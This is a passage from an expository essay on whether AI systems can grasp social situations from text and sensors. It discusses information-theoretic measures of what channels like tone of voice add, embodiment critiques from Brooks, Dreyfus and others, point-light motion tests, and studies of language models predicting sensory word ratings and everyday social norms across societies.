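The text alone provides R + U(text). Text and sensor together provide R + U(text) + U(sensor) + S, as *Information-Theoretic Decomposition for Multimodal Interaction Learning* (2026) also sets out. Subtracting the first from the second gives

I(Y; X | T) = U(sensor) + S

By this measure, redundant information doesn't count, so a sensor that only confirms the text adds nothing. It may still be useful as a backup.

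### Kind words in a flat voice

Suppose another resident, a sharp-tongued man, makes 100 remarks to the staff. The words are kind or rude, the tone is warm or flat, and each of the four combinations occurs 25 times. Y is whether he means what he says, which determines whether the staff should thank him or ask what went wrong.

| Words | Tone | Remarks | Does he mean it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind | Warm | 25 | Yes |
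| Kind | Flat | 25 | No, he is being sarcastic |
| Rude | Warm | 25 | No, he is teasing |
| Rude | Flat | 25 | Yes |

He means 50 of the 100 remarks, so H(Y) is 1 bit. Of the 50 kind remarks he means 25, and the same goes for the rude ones, so the words alone leave the uncertainty at 1 bit. The tone alone does no better, since he means half of what he says warmly and half of what he says flatly. With both, no uncertainty is left:

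I(Y; X | T) = 1 − 0 = 1 bit

All of the information about sincerity is synergistic, meaning that it is available only when tone is combined with other signals. Someone who tested the microphone alone would find no relationship between tone and sincerity, and might reject the microphone as useless.

Real tones are less reliable, because a flat voice might come from a cold. If the system gets the tone wrong one time in ten, about 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain and the microphone adds 0.53. The split between unique and synergistic information also depends on the person's habits. If the man never said anything rude, a flat tone would reveal the sarcasm by itself. With no errors in reading tone, the microphone would still add 1 bit, but as unique information.

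### Measurements on real speech

Yadavalli, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) estimated this quantity for the sound of speech in *What Do Prosody and Text Convey?* They trained some models to predict a feature of a sentence from its transcript and others to predict it from the recording. Better predictions mean less remaining uncertainty about the feature. A recording contains the words as well as the tone, so subtracting the information in the text from the information in the recording gives what the sound adds.

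In 690 utterances from television comedies, the sound added 0.20 bits of information about whether an utterance was sarcastic. Half of them were, so there was 1 bit of uncertainty to begin with. The sound removed about a fifth of it, while the transcript alone removed almost nothing. For emotion in podcasts, with ten categories, the sound added 0.46 bits. It also added 0.38 bits about whether a sentence was a question, but Yadavalli and colleagues had first deleted the question marks, which would have provided most of that information in ordinary writing.

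These figures probably overstate what sound adds for a current system. Each model was given only one sentence, but earlier lines of dialogue help reveal sarcasm. The text models were versions of GPT-2, from 2019. A weak text model misses information in the words, and after the subtraction that information is counted as coming from the sound.

Liang and colleagues analysed the same comedy clips with a different method and attributed 0.30 bits to synergy (information available only from the channels combined), 0.14 to redundancy (information the channels share) and 0.01 to each channel alone. That fits the idea that sarcasm lies in a mismatch between words and delivery. People who rated a sample of the clips, however, attributed about as much to the words alone as to the combination, and their agreement on those two ratings was no better than chance.

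Liang and colleagues also found synergy in data collected without a camera or microphone. They related the words that 17 adolescents typed on their phones, and the timing of their keystrokes, to the mood each reported every morning. Synergy came to 0.40 bits, redundancy to 0.12 and unique information to 0.04. With so few participants these estimates are uncertain, but they suggest that how someone types may matter mainly in combination with what they type.

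The measure is an average, so it gives little weight to rare events. If a smell sensor in a care home perfectly detected a problem that occurs on one visit in a hundred and that nothing else would reveal, it would add only 0.08 bits, less than half of what sound adds about sarcasm, even though that visit may matter most. The result also depends on who judges what is fitting. If the judges read only transcripts, they can't take a slumped posture into account, and a camera will look less useful than it is.

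### Many channels, and the difficulty of combining them

Researchers have many signals to try. In *A Vision for Multisensory Intelligence*, Liang (2026) surveys thermal and depth cameras, radio signals that can reveal what is behind a wall, gloves that record touch, gas sensors for smell, and wearables that track the body's state. Liang also notes that language models already have some social common sense without any of these.

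A model may not use all the information present in the signals. In the sarcasm example, a simple model might score the words and the tone separately and add the two scores, but no choice of scores would separate the insincere remarks from the sincere ones. The two insincere combinations (kind words in a flat tone, rude words in a warm tone) contain the same four elements as the two sincere ones, so both pairs have the same total, and the insincere remarks can't both score higher than the sincere ones. The model has to let the tone change how it scores the words. Across ten kinds of model, Liang and colleagues found synergy the hardest type of information to capture, with an average of 0.21 bits against 0.41 for redundancy.

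Contrastive learning, a popular training method, has a similar weakness. It trains two encoders, which turn raw data into vectors, to give similar vectors to data recorded together and dissimilar vectors to data recorded apart. According to Liang's survey, theory shows that this captures the redundant information in two channels but not the rest. The sharp-tongued man's words and tones are statistically independent, so there would be nothing for this method to match. Researchers have proposed extensions to capture the other kinds of information.

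Training on several channels at once can also go wrong. A model may come to rely on one channel and ignore the others, a problem called modality collapse. Researchers can detect it by removing an input and testing the model again. Channels can also interfere with each other, or the model may overfit one (fit the training examples too closely to generalise) while still improving on another. Lining up the data is hard too, because a gesture may belong to one word, a whole sentence or nothing in particular, and because text comes in separate pieces while sound and movement are continuous.

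Sensors also break, or residents switch them off. Liang points out that a missing channel is easier to cope with when its information was redundant than when it was synergistic. If the microphone fails in the sharp-tongued man's room, the system still has his words, but its judgment of whether he means them is no better than chance.

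## The view that it takes a body, a stake or an upbringing

Some critics think that a device on the resident's shelf would miss something important however many channels it recorded, but they disagree about what. Some say it lacks a body that acts on things, others that it has no needs of its own, and others that it has never lived among people. Something can have one of these features without the others. For example, a factory robot can move objects without having needs, and a cat has needs but doesn't understand that "I'm fine" can be a request to drop the subject.

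### A body that acts

The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued around 1990, in essays such as *Elephants Don't Play Chess*, that engineers should build intelligence up from perception and movement. Many AI programs of the time reasoned about descriptions that people had prepared for them, such as a list of the blocks on a table. Brooks thought that the people who prepared the list had already done the hardest part, picking out the few things in a scene that matter. He also pointed out that the ability to get around in the world took far longer to evolve than language or reasoning, and he saw this as a sign that it was the harder problem. His own robots sensed the room afresh instead of consulting a central description or stored map. Simple behaviours, such as avoiding obstacles and wandering, connected their sensors to their motors.

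Engineers had fluent language models well before they had dependable household robots, although Brooks expected language and reasoning to be fairly simple to add once a machine could perceive and move. Machines therefore need not follow the evolutionary order. His point about preparation has held up better, and it applies to cameras as well as to written files, because a fixed camera covers only the part of the room that its installer chose.

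The psychologist James J. Gibson coined the word "affordance" for what an environment lets an animal do. A chair affords sitting and a ladder affords climbing, but only to a creature of the right size and strength. *Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI* (Pezzulo, Nuzzi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a lion approaching a gazelle. As the lion gets closer, it becomes able to reach the gazelle, and the gazelle loses some of its ways of escape, though neither animal has changed. Gibson held that we see what we can do with things as directly as we see their shapes, and that other people offer the richest affordances. In the care home, the bedside table affords putting down the tray, and the resident's shoulder may or may not afford a comforting touch.

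### Fanning a fire with a map

*A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* notes that language models know many affordances, mostly because people write about them. The psychologist Arthur Glenberg and the cognitive scientist Cameron Jones argue in The Conversation that a model without a body cannot work out the rest. A paper map can fan a fire because of its weight and shape, and because people have hands and arms to wave it. Everyday objects have countless such uses, and nobody has written most of them down. On this argument, a model that learns which words follow which will pick up the recorded uses but cannot discover others.

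According to the workshop report *Embodied, Situated, and Grounded Intelligence* (2022), Glenberg's view is that people judge whether an object would work for an unusual purpose by simulating the action with the systems they use for perceiving and moving. He and a colleague first tested a computer model on such cases in 2000. Unlike people, the model was not sensitive to the difference between sentences in which a man dries his feet with his shirt and with his glasses. A team that included Jones repeated the test in 2022 with GPT-3, a text-only model from OpenAI. GPT-3 did better than the older model but clearly worse than people. It ranked a stone above a map for fanning coals, and a hairpin above a warm thermos for smoothing a skirt.

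GPT-4 later got these questions right. Glenberg and Jones suggest that it may have learned from earlier inputs, or benefited from its size or its training on images. They then found a new question that defeated it. GPT-4 said that a cup with the bottom cut off would hold water better than a light bulb with the bottom cut off. (Turned over, the bulb is a small glass bowl.)

A fair test gives people and AI the same new problems, because a critic can always invent another puzzle and people would fail some of them too. In *Reasoning about Affordances*, Gjerde, Cheung and Lagnado (2025) gave 100 people and two OpenAI models 20 tasks in which the usual tool was missing. To replace a hammer, for instance, they had to choose a saucepan over a screwdriver, even though screwdrivers are more closely associated with hammers. When told to assess each object before answering, GPT-4o chose correctly 85%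 of the time, less than one percentage point below people. Without that instruction, it scored at least 12 points below them. In a second experiment, showing pictures of the objects instead of their names made little difference to GPT-4o's score and lowered that of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Most of the people said they had visualised the objects, and about a quarter said they had reasoned about the objects' properties. GPT-4o may therefore have reached the same answers in a different way. Even if it did, Glenberg and Jones could still be wrong about what a system without a body can work out.

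Their argument is stronger when the model isn't told what the object is. In *AFFORDANCE20Q*, Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026) designed a game in which a model sees eight possible uses for a hidden object. It can ask up to 20 yes-or-no questions about the object's material, shape, size and surface to find the use that fits. Without the object's name, it can't simply remember that knives cut. The best of 15 models won 45.9% of its games, compared with 12.5% for guessing, and people did about 20 percentage points better than that model. The models included GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which newer models have since overtaken.

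Part of the trouble, however, was that the models kept asking questions that ruled little out. A simple procedure that also had no body won 51.2% of the time by working from lists of typical objects and always asking the most informative question. Giving models written rules about which shapes and materials permit which uses raised some scores by up to 15.2 points, and any part of the gap that more text closes was not due to a lack of hands.

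The care worker's body also differs from the resident's. She can get out of a low armchair, but the resident can't. She has never been eighty-four, so she learned about this difficulty by watching residents and listening to them. A device on the shelf could in principle learn about it the same way.

If an acting body is essential, a model with only cameras and microphones should be poor at judging uses of objects that nobody has described, and it should improve once it can handle objects itself. The gap between the model with a body and the one without should be widest when someone is helping a frail person to stand. It is harder to see why a model would need hands to notice that someone said "I'm fine" late and in a flat voice.

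### A body with needs

Most discussion of embodiment concerns robots. In *Embodiment in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Kadambi, Aziz-Zadeh and colleagues (2025) call this kind of embodiment external, meaning that a system interacts with a physical or virtual world. They think AI research has neglected internal embodiment, the continuous monitoring of one's own internal states. An animal, for example, registers hunger, cold and fatigue, and acts to keep its body within the narrow limits in which it can survive.

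Kadambi and colleagues think that these inner states also shape how people understand one another. Someone who hears "Where is the salt?" at dinner takes it as a request, and draws on a sense of where her own hand is, what reaching feels like and what the speaker wants. Parts of the brain active when a person performs an action are also active when she watches someone else perform it, and the researchers report similar overlaps for touch and emotional empathy. On this view, the care worker recognises exhaustion in a stooped back partly because she has had to manage exhaustion herself, and a model lacks that experience even if it can describe fatigue.

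UCLA Health's *AI can describe human experiences but lacks experience in an actual 'body'* reports that the internal variables the researchers propose need not copy biology. They could be persistent signals that track uncertainty, processing load and confidence, which software without a robot body could also have. One of the researchers, Marco Iacoboni, argues that a system has no intrinsic reason to avoid overconfident errors if they have no internal consequences for it. But a signal that makes a device hesitate when it is unsure would not necessarily help it recognise grief.

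Kadambi and colleagues support the link with social behaviour by citing simulated agents that learned to help each other only when their internal states were coupled, so that one agent's need affected the other. The coupling in effect gave each agent a reason to help, and a direct reward for helping might have worked as well. The result therefore supports giving a system a stake in someone's welfare more than giving it anything like a body.

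### Dots turned by 20 degrees

The evidence that has attracted the most attention is a perceptual test. In a point-light display, about a dozen dots mark the main joints of a body and everything else is black. When the dots move, viewers recognise a person almost at once and can often tell what the person is doing.

Kadambi and colleagues showed models a still image of such a figure, with its limbs stretched away from the body. Gemini 2.0, a Google model, mistook the upright figure for a constellation, while other Gemini versions did much better. When the researchers rotated the image by 20 degrees, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro all failed. They tested three models on one image and gave no count of repeated trials, so the result can't establish how often the models fail.

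Some of the same researchers ran a much larger test with moving figures. In *Evaluating point-light biological motion in multimodal large language models* (2025), Kadambi, Iacoboni and colleagues used 228 clips, 70 of which showed people interacting. Six models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose among three descriptions of each clip. They averaged 38% for single figures and 35% for interactions. Guessing would give 33%, and two people scored about 93%.

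The models received only eight consecutive frames from each clip, each 128 pixels square. At 30 frames a second that is about a quarter of a second, which is very little time to tell mopping from sweeping. Kadambi, Iacoboni and colleagues list sparse sampling among the technical causes. Models also have trouble producing dot figures. In *Can Large Models Fool the Eye?*, Chen, Deng and colleagues (2025) asked 53 models to make them, and over 90% could not make a basic human one.

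So these models did handle dot figures badly. UCLA Health attributes people's success to "a lifetime of bodily experience", but also reports that even newborns recognise the figures. Newborns have hardly begun to act on the world, so the two statements fit together poorly. (Kadambi, Iacoboni and colleagues do raise the possibility that the ability develops before birth.)

Unfamiliarity is a rival explanation, and it applies to people too. In *Comparing Biological Motion Perception in Two Distinct Human Societies*, turning walking figures upside down cut observers' accuracy from 99% to 66%, even though the observers had bodies. Twenty degrees is a much smaller turn, so the models are clearly more fragile, but this kind of fragility can come from what an observer is used to seeing. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Experience modulates gaze behavior and the effectiveness of information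 pickup*, studied dancers who perform while hanging upside down in the air. *Extended visuomotor experience with inverted movements can overcome the inversion effect* reports that long experience of inverted movement can overcome the difficulty. Such dancers have both performed the movements and watched others perform them, so studying them can't show which kind of experience helps.

Networks without bodies offer a cleaner comparison. In *Flow Snapshot Neurons in Action*, Han, Wang and Zhang (2024) trained a network on ordinary videos of ten actions, using only the movement of parts of the picture. Although it had never seen a dot figure, it identified 69% of actions from six dots, compared with 10% for guessing. When the researchers trained and tested it on 60 actions, it identified only about 20%, but the six standard video models they compared it with each identified less than 7%.

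In *Appearance-free Action Recognition*, Kumar and Giese (2026) tested how well video models and people recognise five exercises, such as lunges and pull-ups, from motion alone. They transferred the motion from normal videos to visual noise or scattered dots. Their own network, trained only on the normal videos, scored 68% on the noise and 64% on the dots. People scored 84% and 79%, and guessing would score 20%. Most other video models did little better than guessing. When Kumar and Giese removed a component that gives more weight to neighbouring points moving together, their network's score on the dots fell to 33%. Neither version of the network had a body, so a detail of the design caused the difference.

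### People who have never had arms

Researchers can test the bodily explanation by studying people with unusual bodies. If someone born without arms recognises arm movements as well as anyone else, recognising them can't require covertly imitating them. *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment* describes this as an obvious test of theories that say understanding depends on bodily experience.

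*Effector-specific motor simulation supplements core action recognition processes in adverse conditions* (Vannuscorps and Caramazza, 2023) compared eight people born with no arms or severely shortened ones with 27 others. Participants watched clips of an actress miming actions such as playing the guitar, and the clips grew longer until the viewer could name the action. The people without typical arms needed to see no more of the clip than the others.

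The same actions became harder for them to recognise when shown as moving dots. The seven participants who had legs named a median of 10 out of 20 arm actions, compared with 14 for the comparison group. For 20 actions that relied on the legs, the medians were 18 and 17. The eighth participant, who had neither arms nor legs, did worse than the comparison group on both sets of actions. Experience of making a movement seems to help people recognise it when they can see very little of it.

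This gives Kadambi and colleagues some support, since the dot figure is the kind of stimulus for which having a body helps. But that also makes their test a poor guide to ordinary seeing, in which the whole person is visible. *Efficient recognition of facial expressions does not require motor simulation* concludes that vision alone can be enough, because some people whose faces have been paralysed from birth recognise expressions efficiently. They may have developed unusually good visual skills to compensate. If so, better vision can sometimes substitute for bodily experience, which would support the case for cameras.

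The models' image processing and training data explain the rotated-figure result at least as well as their lack of a body does. Kadambi and colleagues expect better training and architectures to remove such failures, but they regard the missing inner experience as a separate problem that would remain.

### Which comes first, the words or the world

Pezzulo and colleagues make a broader case for needs. Current systems usually learn language first, and engineers add images and actions afterwards. Animals learn in the opposite order. A child has handled cups, dropped a few and seen how people reacted before she learns the word "fragile", so she connects the word to something she already knows.

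Pezzulo and colleagues describe brain circuits that support this kind of learning, including those for finding one's way, seeing what actions the surroundings allow, exploring, and telling the effects of one's own actions from outside events. The circuits that regulate the body's energy and temperature give an animal its own measure of whether things are going well. Pezzulo and colleagues connect these circuits with emotion and empathy, and suggest that some of the circuits they describe also support more abstract thought. For example, when people reason about how competent and popular others are, a brain region that supports navigation shows a pattern of activity similar to the one it shows when they move through space.

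The biology is a reason to suspect that the usual training order leaves something out, but it doesn't show that a machine must learn in the same order as animals. Pezzulo and colleagues acknowledge this, writing that we do not yet know which features of biological learning are fundamental and which are accidents of evolution, and that active and passive learners may arrive at similar representations of some things, such as space.

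If an intuitive grasp of social life requires having needs, adding cameras should help little, because cameras record the surroundings and not the system's own state. Adding lasting internal variables that change what the software attends to should help more, even on a stationary computer. If these variables made no difference to how well the software detected distress, that would count against the claim, at least in the version that UCLA Health describes. No sensor reading could confirm or refute the stronger claim that the system must feel hunger and fatigue.

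### Something has to matter

Hunger and fatigue explain why an animal cares about anything, but not how people know how long a silence in a care home can acceptably last. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus thought that people learn such things by growing up in shared practices. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), he argued that programmers couldn't give a machine common sense by writing down enough facts and rules, because the machine would also need rules to determine which facts are relevant at the moment, and further rules for applying those rules.

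In Dreyfus's view, people escape this regress because they are already involved in situations that concern them. The photograph on the blanket stands out to the care worker because she is there to look after someone, and she doesn't first have to consider and dismiss details like the colour of the curtains. Dreyfus borrowed an example of social skill from the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu. A return gift is an insult if it comes too soon or is too similar to the original, and people judge this well without knowing any rule for how long to wait or how different the gift should be.

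The regress is a bigger problem for hand-written rules than for today's language models, which learned what people tend to mention and ask about from examples, without being given a list of what is relevant. Chalmers's suggestion that text may contain much of the practical background is a direct answer to this part of Dreyfus's argument.

In 1979 the philosopher John Haugeland wrote that the trouble with artificial intelligence is that "computers don't give a damn". He thought that understanding what people say often depends on having something at stake, such as self-respect or standing with others.

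A good confidence trickster is a problem for this view because he can read a widow's grief accurately without caring about her. Haugeland could reply that the trickster does care about her money, and that this is why he pays attention to her. That seems right, but it weakens the claim, because it means that he needs some goal that makes her feelings relevant, which needn't be kindness. Training and instructions can give software something like such a goal. But unlike the trickster, who bears the consequences if he misjudges the widow, the device on the shelf loses nothing if it leaves the resident alone on a bad day.

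If Haugeland is right, software with sensors should do well when someone has told it what to watch for, but badly when it has to work out for itself what matters. A fair test would be to play it an hour of recordings from an ordinary morning and ask only whether anything needs attention. A more specific question, such as whether the resident looks sad, would tell the software part of what to look for.

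Hasselberger and Lott (2023), in *Where lies the grail?*, distinguish "efficient task-completion" from "intelligent engagement in activity". Delivering breakfast is a task that ends when the tray is on the table, whereas looking after the resident is ongoing, and doing it well includes judging how much breakfast matters that morning. Hasselberger and Lott connect common sense with practical wisdom, which is good judgement about how to act and live. This would explain why a system could complete every task on its list and still misjudge what matters that morning. But an intuitive grasp of situations may need much less than wisdom, since many people who can tell that a guest wants to leave have poor judgement about how to live.

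### Two people in a corridor

In *Participatory Sense-Making* (2007), Hanne De Jaegher and Ezequiel Di Paolo argue that some social understanding arises between people rather than within one person. Their example is two people who meet in a narrow corridor and both step to the same side, then both to the other. Neither wants this to go on, but each person's attempt to end it prolongs it. The interaction has developed its own pattern, which even a complete account of either person's intentions would leave out.

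They define participatory sense-making as the coordination of purposeful activity in a way that changes how each person makes sense of things and can lead people to meanings neither could reach alone. When the care worker puts her hand on the resident's shoulder and the resident doesn't pull away, both learn something from a response that would not have existed if she had stayed in the doorway.

Onlookers still understand a good deal. A passer-by who sees a couple quarrelling behind a window can recognise the quarrel without being part of it, and the care worker saw that something was wrong before she touched anyone. Interaction may matter more for learning, since the passer-by has been in quarrels before, and the care worker has put her hand on many people's shoulders and had some of them pull away.

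On this account, a camera that only records will miss what people would reveal if it interacted with them. A device that speaks and gets answers should do better than one that silently watches the same room. De Jaegher and Di Paolo would probably not count even the talking device as a full participant, because they think only beings that need to keep themselves going can make sense of the world.

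### Madeleine

Collins agrees with Dreyfus that social understanding comes from living among people, but disagrees about how much of a body it takes. He argues that someone can master the language of a practice by talking with its members for long enough, without ever taking part in it. He calls this interactional expertise. Managers of technical projects often have it, and so do some long-serving journalists.

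Collins tested the idea on himself. He had spent years among physicists who study gravitational waves, but he had never done their research. In 2006 he and a physicist from the field each answered a set of technical questions, and nine other researchers in the field tried to tell which answers were the physicist's. Seven couldn't decide, and two chose Collins's.

That shows a person can talk like a practitioner without practising, but Collins came to those conversations with an ordinary body and life. The harder case is Madeleine, whom the neurologist Oliver Sacks described in *The Man Who Mistook His Wife for a Hat* (1985). She was about sixty, had been blind from birth and had cerebral palsy. She had never used her hands, so she had not learned Braille, and she knew books because other people read to her. Sacks found her highly intelligent and remarkably well read.

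The computer scientist Douglas Lenat, who was building a huge database of common-sense facts, cited Madeleine as evidence that common sense doesn't require much of a body. Dreyfus replied that she still had physical feelings and emotions, a body with an inside and an outside, and other people who could move her about in the world, so she could to some extent share their way of dealing with it. Collins returned to her case in a review of Dreyfus's work. He accepted that a community's language reflects the bodies of its members, and that people with quite different bodies would talk about chairs differently or not at all. But he thought that one member could learn the community's language with a body as limited as Madeleine's, as long as she could take part in conversation.

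Both sides accept the same facts about Madeleine, but those facts are weaker evidence than either side would like. She learned to discuss things she could not see or handle, which counts against the idea that each person must act on the world in the usual way to understand what others say about it. Her case doesn't show that understanding is possible without needs or an upbringing, because she knew hunger and pain and her family had looked after her from birth. She was also only one woman, whom a doctor described for general readers, and nobody systematically tested which everyday judgements she found difficult.

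Madeleine's case supports text-only models less than it may seem to, because she could interrupt the person reading to her and ask what a word meant, which a model can't do while training on a library. Collins's interactional expertise also comes from conversation, in which members of a group notice a newcomer's mistakes. If he is right, a microphone should help software more than a robot arm would, because it lets the software hear how people in one particular place talk. A device in the staff room would learn how the night staff speak about the man across the corridor. It would also need to say something wrong about him occasionally and have one of them correct it.

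## How much sensory and social knowledge models take from text

Psychologists measure how closely a word is tied to the senses by asking people to rate it. Volunteers see one word at a time and score how strongly they experience it through sight, hearing, taste, smell, touch and sensations inside the body, and through movements of the hands, legs, mouth, head and torso. Researchers call the average scores sensorimotor norms. The best-known English set, the Lancaster norms, gives each of about 40,000 words eleven scores from 0 to 5. If writing reflects what people perceive, a model trained only on text should be able to predict these scores.

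### Breakfast and longing

Current chatbots are poor subjects for this test, because many were also trained on images and the training data of some may include the published norms. Chen, Parti and colleagues (2026), in *Chinese sensorimotor and embodiment norms for 3,000 lexicalized concepts*, avoided both problems by using word vectors, which are much cruder than chatbots. They collected scores for 3,000 words from 291 speakers of Mandarin, and tried to predict those scores from ready-made vectors based on Chinese web pages and news articles. A word vector is a list of numbers computed from a word's usual neighbours, so words that appear in similar contexts get similar lists.

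For each of the eleven scores, the researchers fitted an equation of the form

predicted score = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

where the x's are the numbers in the word's vector. The method, ridge regression, chooses the weights w that minimise

sum of (actual score − predicted score)² + α × sum of w²

The second part penalises large weights. That stops the equation from fitting accidents in the data, but it also pulls predictions towards the average. The researchers fitted the equation on nine tenths of the words, predicted the remaining tenth, and repeated this until they had a prediction for every word from an equation fitted without it. Two of their examples show the result:

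| | Breakfast: people | Breakfast: predicted | Longing: people | Longing: predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sight | 3.60 | 3.26 | 1.45 | 2.10 |
| Taste | 4.50 | 3.04 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Smell | 3.90 | 2.31 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| Inside the body | 2.95 | 2.37 | 4.15 | 3.61 |

The predicted scores are less extreme than the actual ones but follow a similar pattern, linking breakfast with taste and smell, and longing with what people feel inside. Across the 2,859 words that had vectors, the rank correlation between predicted and actual scores averaged 0.62, ranging from 0.39 for taste to 0.78 for sight.

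*Words that make SENSE* (Gupta, Mintz and Thomason, 2026) similarly used three kinds of text-only vectors and a small neural network to predict sensory scores for 34,110 English words and phrases. Converted to the 0–5 scale, the typical error was about 0.6 points, compared with 0.8 when every word is given the average score. The vectors therefore contain sensory information, though the improvement is modest.

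Some of that information seems to be in the spelling. Gupta and colleagues showed 281 students sets of seven nonsense words and asked which three best suited a particular sense. Their program had given one such word, "crilollering", the highest possible score for hearing. The students' choices correlated with the program's scores at 0.69 for hearing and 0.73 for sensations inside the body, but there was no significant correlation for smell or touch.

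### Why smell looks both easy and hard to predict

The two studies appear to disagree about taste and smell. Taste had the lowest correlation in the Chinese data, but Gupta and colleagues had their smallest errors on these two senses and concluded that text captures them well.

Most of the disagreement comes from how the studies measured success. Few words have much to do with taste or smell, and over 80% of the Chinese words scored below 1 on each. A program that predicts near zero for all of those words will make only small errors. But a rank correlation depends on the order of the whole list, including words barely related to taste, such as "theory" and "Tuesday", which no program could be expected to rank correctly.

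People agree less about how strongly words relate to taste and smell than about how strongly they relate to hearing. *Exploring Multimodal Perception in Large Language Models Through Perceptual Strength Ratings* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2025) repeatedly split the people who had rated 3,611 English words into two groups of ten and compared the groups' scores. The rank correlation was 0.78 for hearing, but only 0.56 for smell and 0.47 for taste. This agreement between people is the human ceiling, the most that a model can be expected to reach, and OpenAI's GPT-4 had already reached it for both taste and smell. Yet by a measure that gives more weight to large differences between words, the Chinese raters agreed more about taste than about any other sense. People are sure that breakfast has a taste and longing does not, and are unsure only about how to rank words with hardly any taste. Text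 seems to convey about as much about taste as people agree on.

The scores, though, record only how strongly a word evokes smell, not which smell, so "coffee" and "urine" could get the same score. They also don't describe the smell of any particular room. A text-only model can learn from its training text what a smell of urine may mean in an old person's room, but not that a particular resident's room smells of it this morning.

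### Laughing at a job interview

Social knowledge might be harder to get from text, since people seldom write down the rules of ordinary behaviour. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of language models on 555 scenarios. Each scenario paired one of 37 kinds of behaviour, such as laughing, reading or belching, with one of 15 situations, such as a job interview, a bus or a church. Each of 555 Americans rated 50 randomly chosen scenarios on a scale from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate). The researchers then asked the models to estimate the average rating for each scenario.

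GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model from early 2025, was off by 0.68 points on average, and its estimates explained 89% of the variation between scenarios. All 555 people were further from the average than that. People had to answer in whole numbers, and when the researchers rounded the model's estimates to match, it still beat 553 of the 555. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each beat at least 96% of the people, even after rounding.

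This counts heavily against the idea that everyday norms are missing from what models learn. (It doesn't quite show that text alone is enough, as Strimling and colleagues suggest, because all four models also accept images. But they probably learned more about job interviews from reading than from photographs.)

The models shared many of their mistakes. All four rated mumbling at the movies much less acceptable than people did. Strimling and colleagues suggest that the word "mumble" is usually a criticism, although mumbling is the considerate way to talk in a cinema. People rated reading in church 6.4, presumably because they pictured a hymn book, while GPT-4.5 rated it 2.7. GPT-5 rated it too high, so not every mistake reflects a fixed limit of learning from text.

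### Why an average suits a model

The people and the models had different tasks. People gave their own opinions, and the researchers measured how far each one was from the average. Suppose half the raters give crying on a bus a 3 and the other half give it a 7. The average is 5, so every rater is off by 2 points, while a model that answers 5 is right even though no rater chose it. Strimling and colleagues reply that someone judging what is appropriate is estimating a shared standard. That is plausible for belching in church, but less so for crying on a bus.

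A follow-up study, *Large language models outperform humans at estimating society's everyday norms*, removed much of this difference by asking 320 people to make estimates for the same scenarios. Six models still clearly outperformed the average person. People often gave extreme answers, even when asked what the population would say on average. But their mistakes differed from person to person, so combining their estimates greatly improved accuracy, while combining the models' estimates helped little.

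Some simple algebra shows why. If each estimate contains a shared error s and an independent error with variance v, the average of n estimates has an expected squared error of

s² + v/n

In an invented example, if people share an error of 0.5 points and each adds an independent error of about 2, one person is typically off by about 2.1 points and the average of 100 people by 0.5. If models share an error of 0.8 and each adds only 0.2 of its own, one model is off by 0.82 and the average of six by 0.80. A single model is therefore more accurate than a single person but less accurate than a crowd. We would expect this of a model trained on the writing of millions of people, because most individual quirks cancel out during training. In the follow-up, the most accurate estimates came from combining people with models, since the two make different mistakes.

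The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *LLM knowledge of social norms* (2025), thinks the comparison was instead biased towards humans, because human answers define what counts as correct. He is right that this favours people as a group, but scoring individuals against an average still favours the model. Häggström adds that knowing a norm is different from being inclined to follow it, and the scenarios test only knowledge.

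Knowing how to react when somebody breaks a norm is a separate skill from judging what is appropriate. *Beyond Right and Wrong* (2026) reports that several commercial models' judgments of whether situations were appropriate were similar to people's, but that the models studied were more punitive than people in their responses and quicker to intervene. Those responses lacked the kind of restraint the care worker showed by putting down the tray and leaving for ten minutes.

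The scenarios are also already described for the model, so, as with Chalmers's image spelled out in text, somebody else has noticed the relevant details. To present the care worker's problem this way, one would have to tell the model that a resident who says she is fine is grieving for her husband, then ask how appropriate it is to start a conversation with her. High scores on the 555 scenarios are good evidence of social knowledge, but they provide little evidence about whether a model could recognize for itself that there was a question to ask.

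### The same behaviour in ninety societies

Several of the same researchers then looked beyond the United States. In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) used ratings of 150 scenarios by more than 25,000 people in 90 societies. They asked GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to estimate each society's average rating for each scenario.

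The models underestimated how much societies differ, and the spread of their estimates across societies was less than half the real spread. They were poor at identifying which societies were stricter about a given behaviour. The correlation between estimated and actual ratings across societies, averaged over the scenarios, was between 0.23 and 0.33. Asking in the local language helped only a little. Algerians and Saudis answered the same Arabic questionnaire differently, and no model reproduced that difference in either English or Arabic. When the researchers named no society, three of the four models gave ratings closest to their own estimates for the United States.

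The models did better on kissing and flirting than on talking or reading a newspaper. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people discuss differences over vulgar behaviour more openly in writing. That fits with reporting bias, since a travel writer will warn readers about kissing in the street but probably won't mention where it is fine to read a newspaper.

Few people could guess how Algerians and Saudis differ in their views of ordinary behaviour, so the models might still do well compared with the average person. But a care home wants someone who knows how things are done locally, and even knowledge of a particular society is broad for that purpose. Eriksson and colleagues also leave open whether the models lack the knowledge or the questions fail to bring it out.

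### Which mug?

Someone in a shared kitchen asks for a mug, and there are three within reach, one clean and two with old coffee in them. If she is about to have a drink, she wants the clean one, but if she is washing up, she probably wants the dirty ones. *Where Norms and References Collide* (Abrams, Eskandari Miandoab and colleagues, 2026) introduces SNIC, a test made up of requests like this, where a social norm settles which object the speaker means. The norms include cooking with clean tools and leaving things alone while someone is using them. In some scenes two norms conflict, for instance when a room contains both dirty items and a hazard that should be dealt with first.

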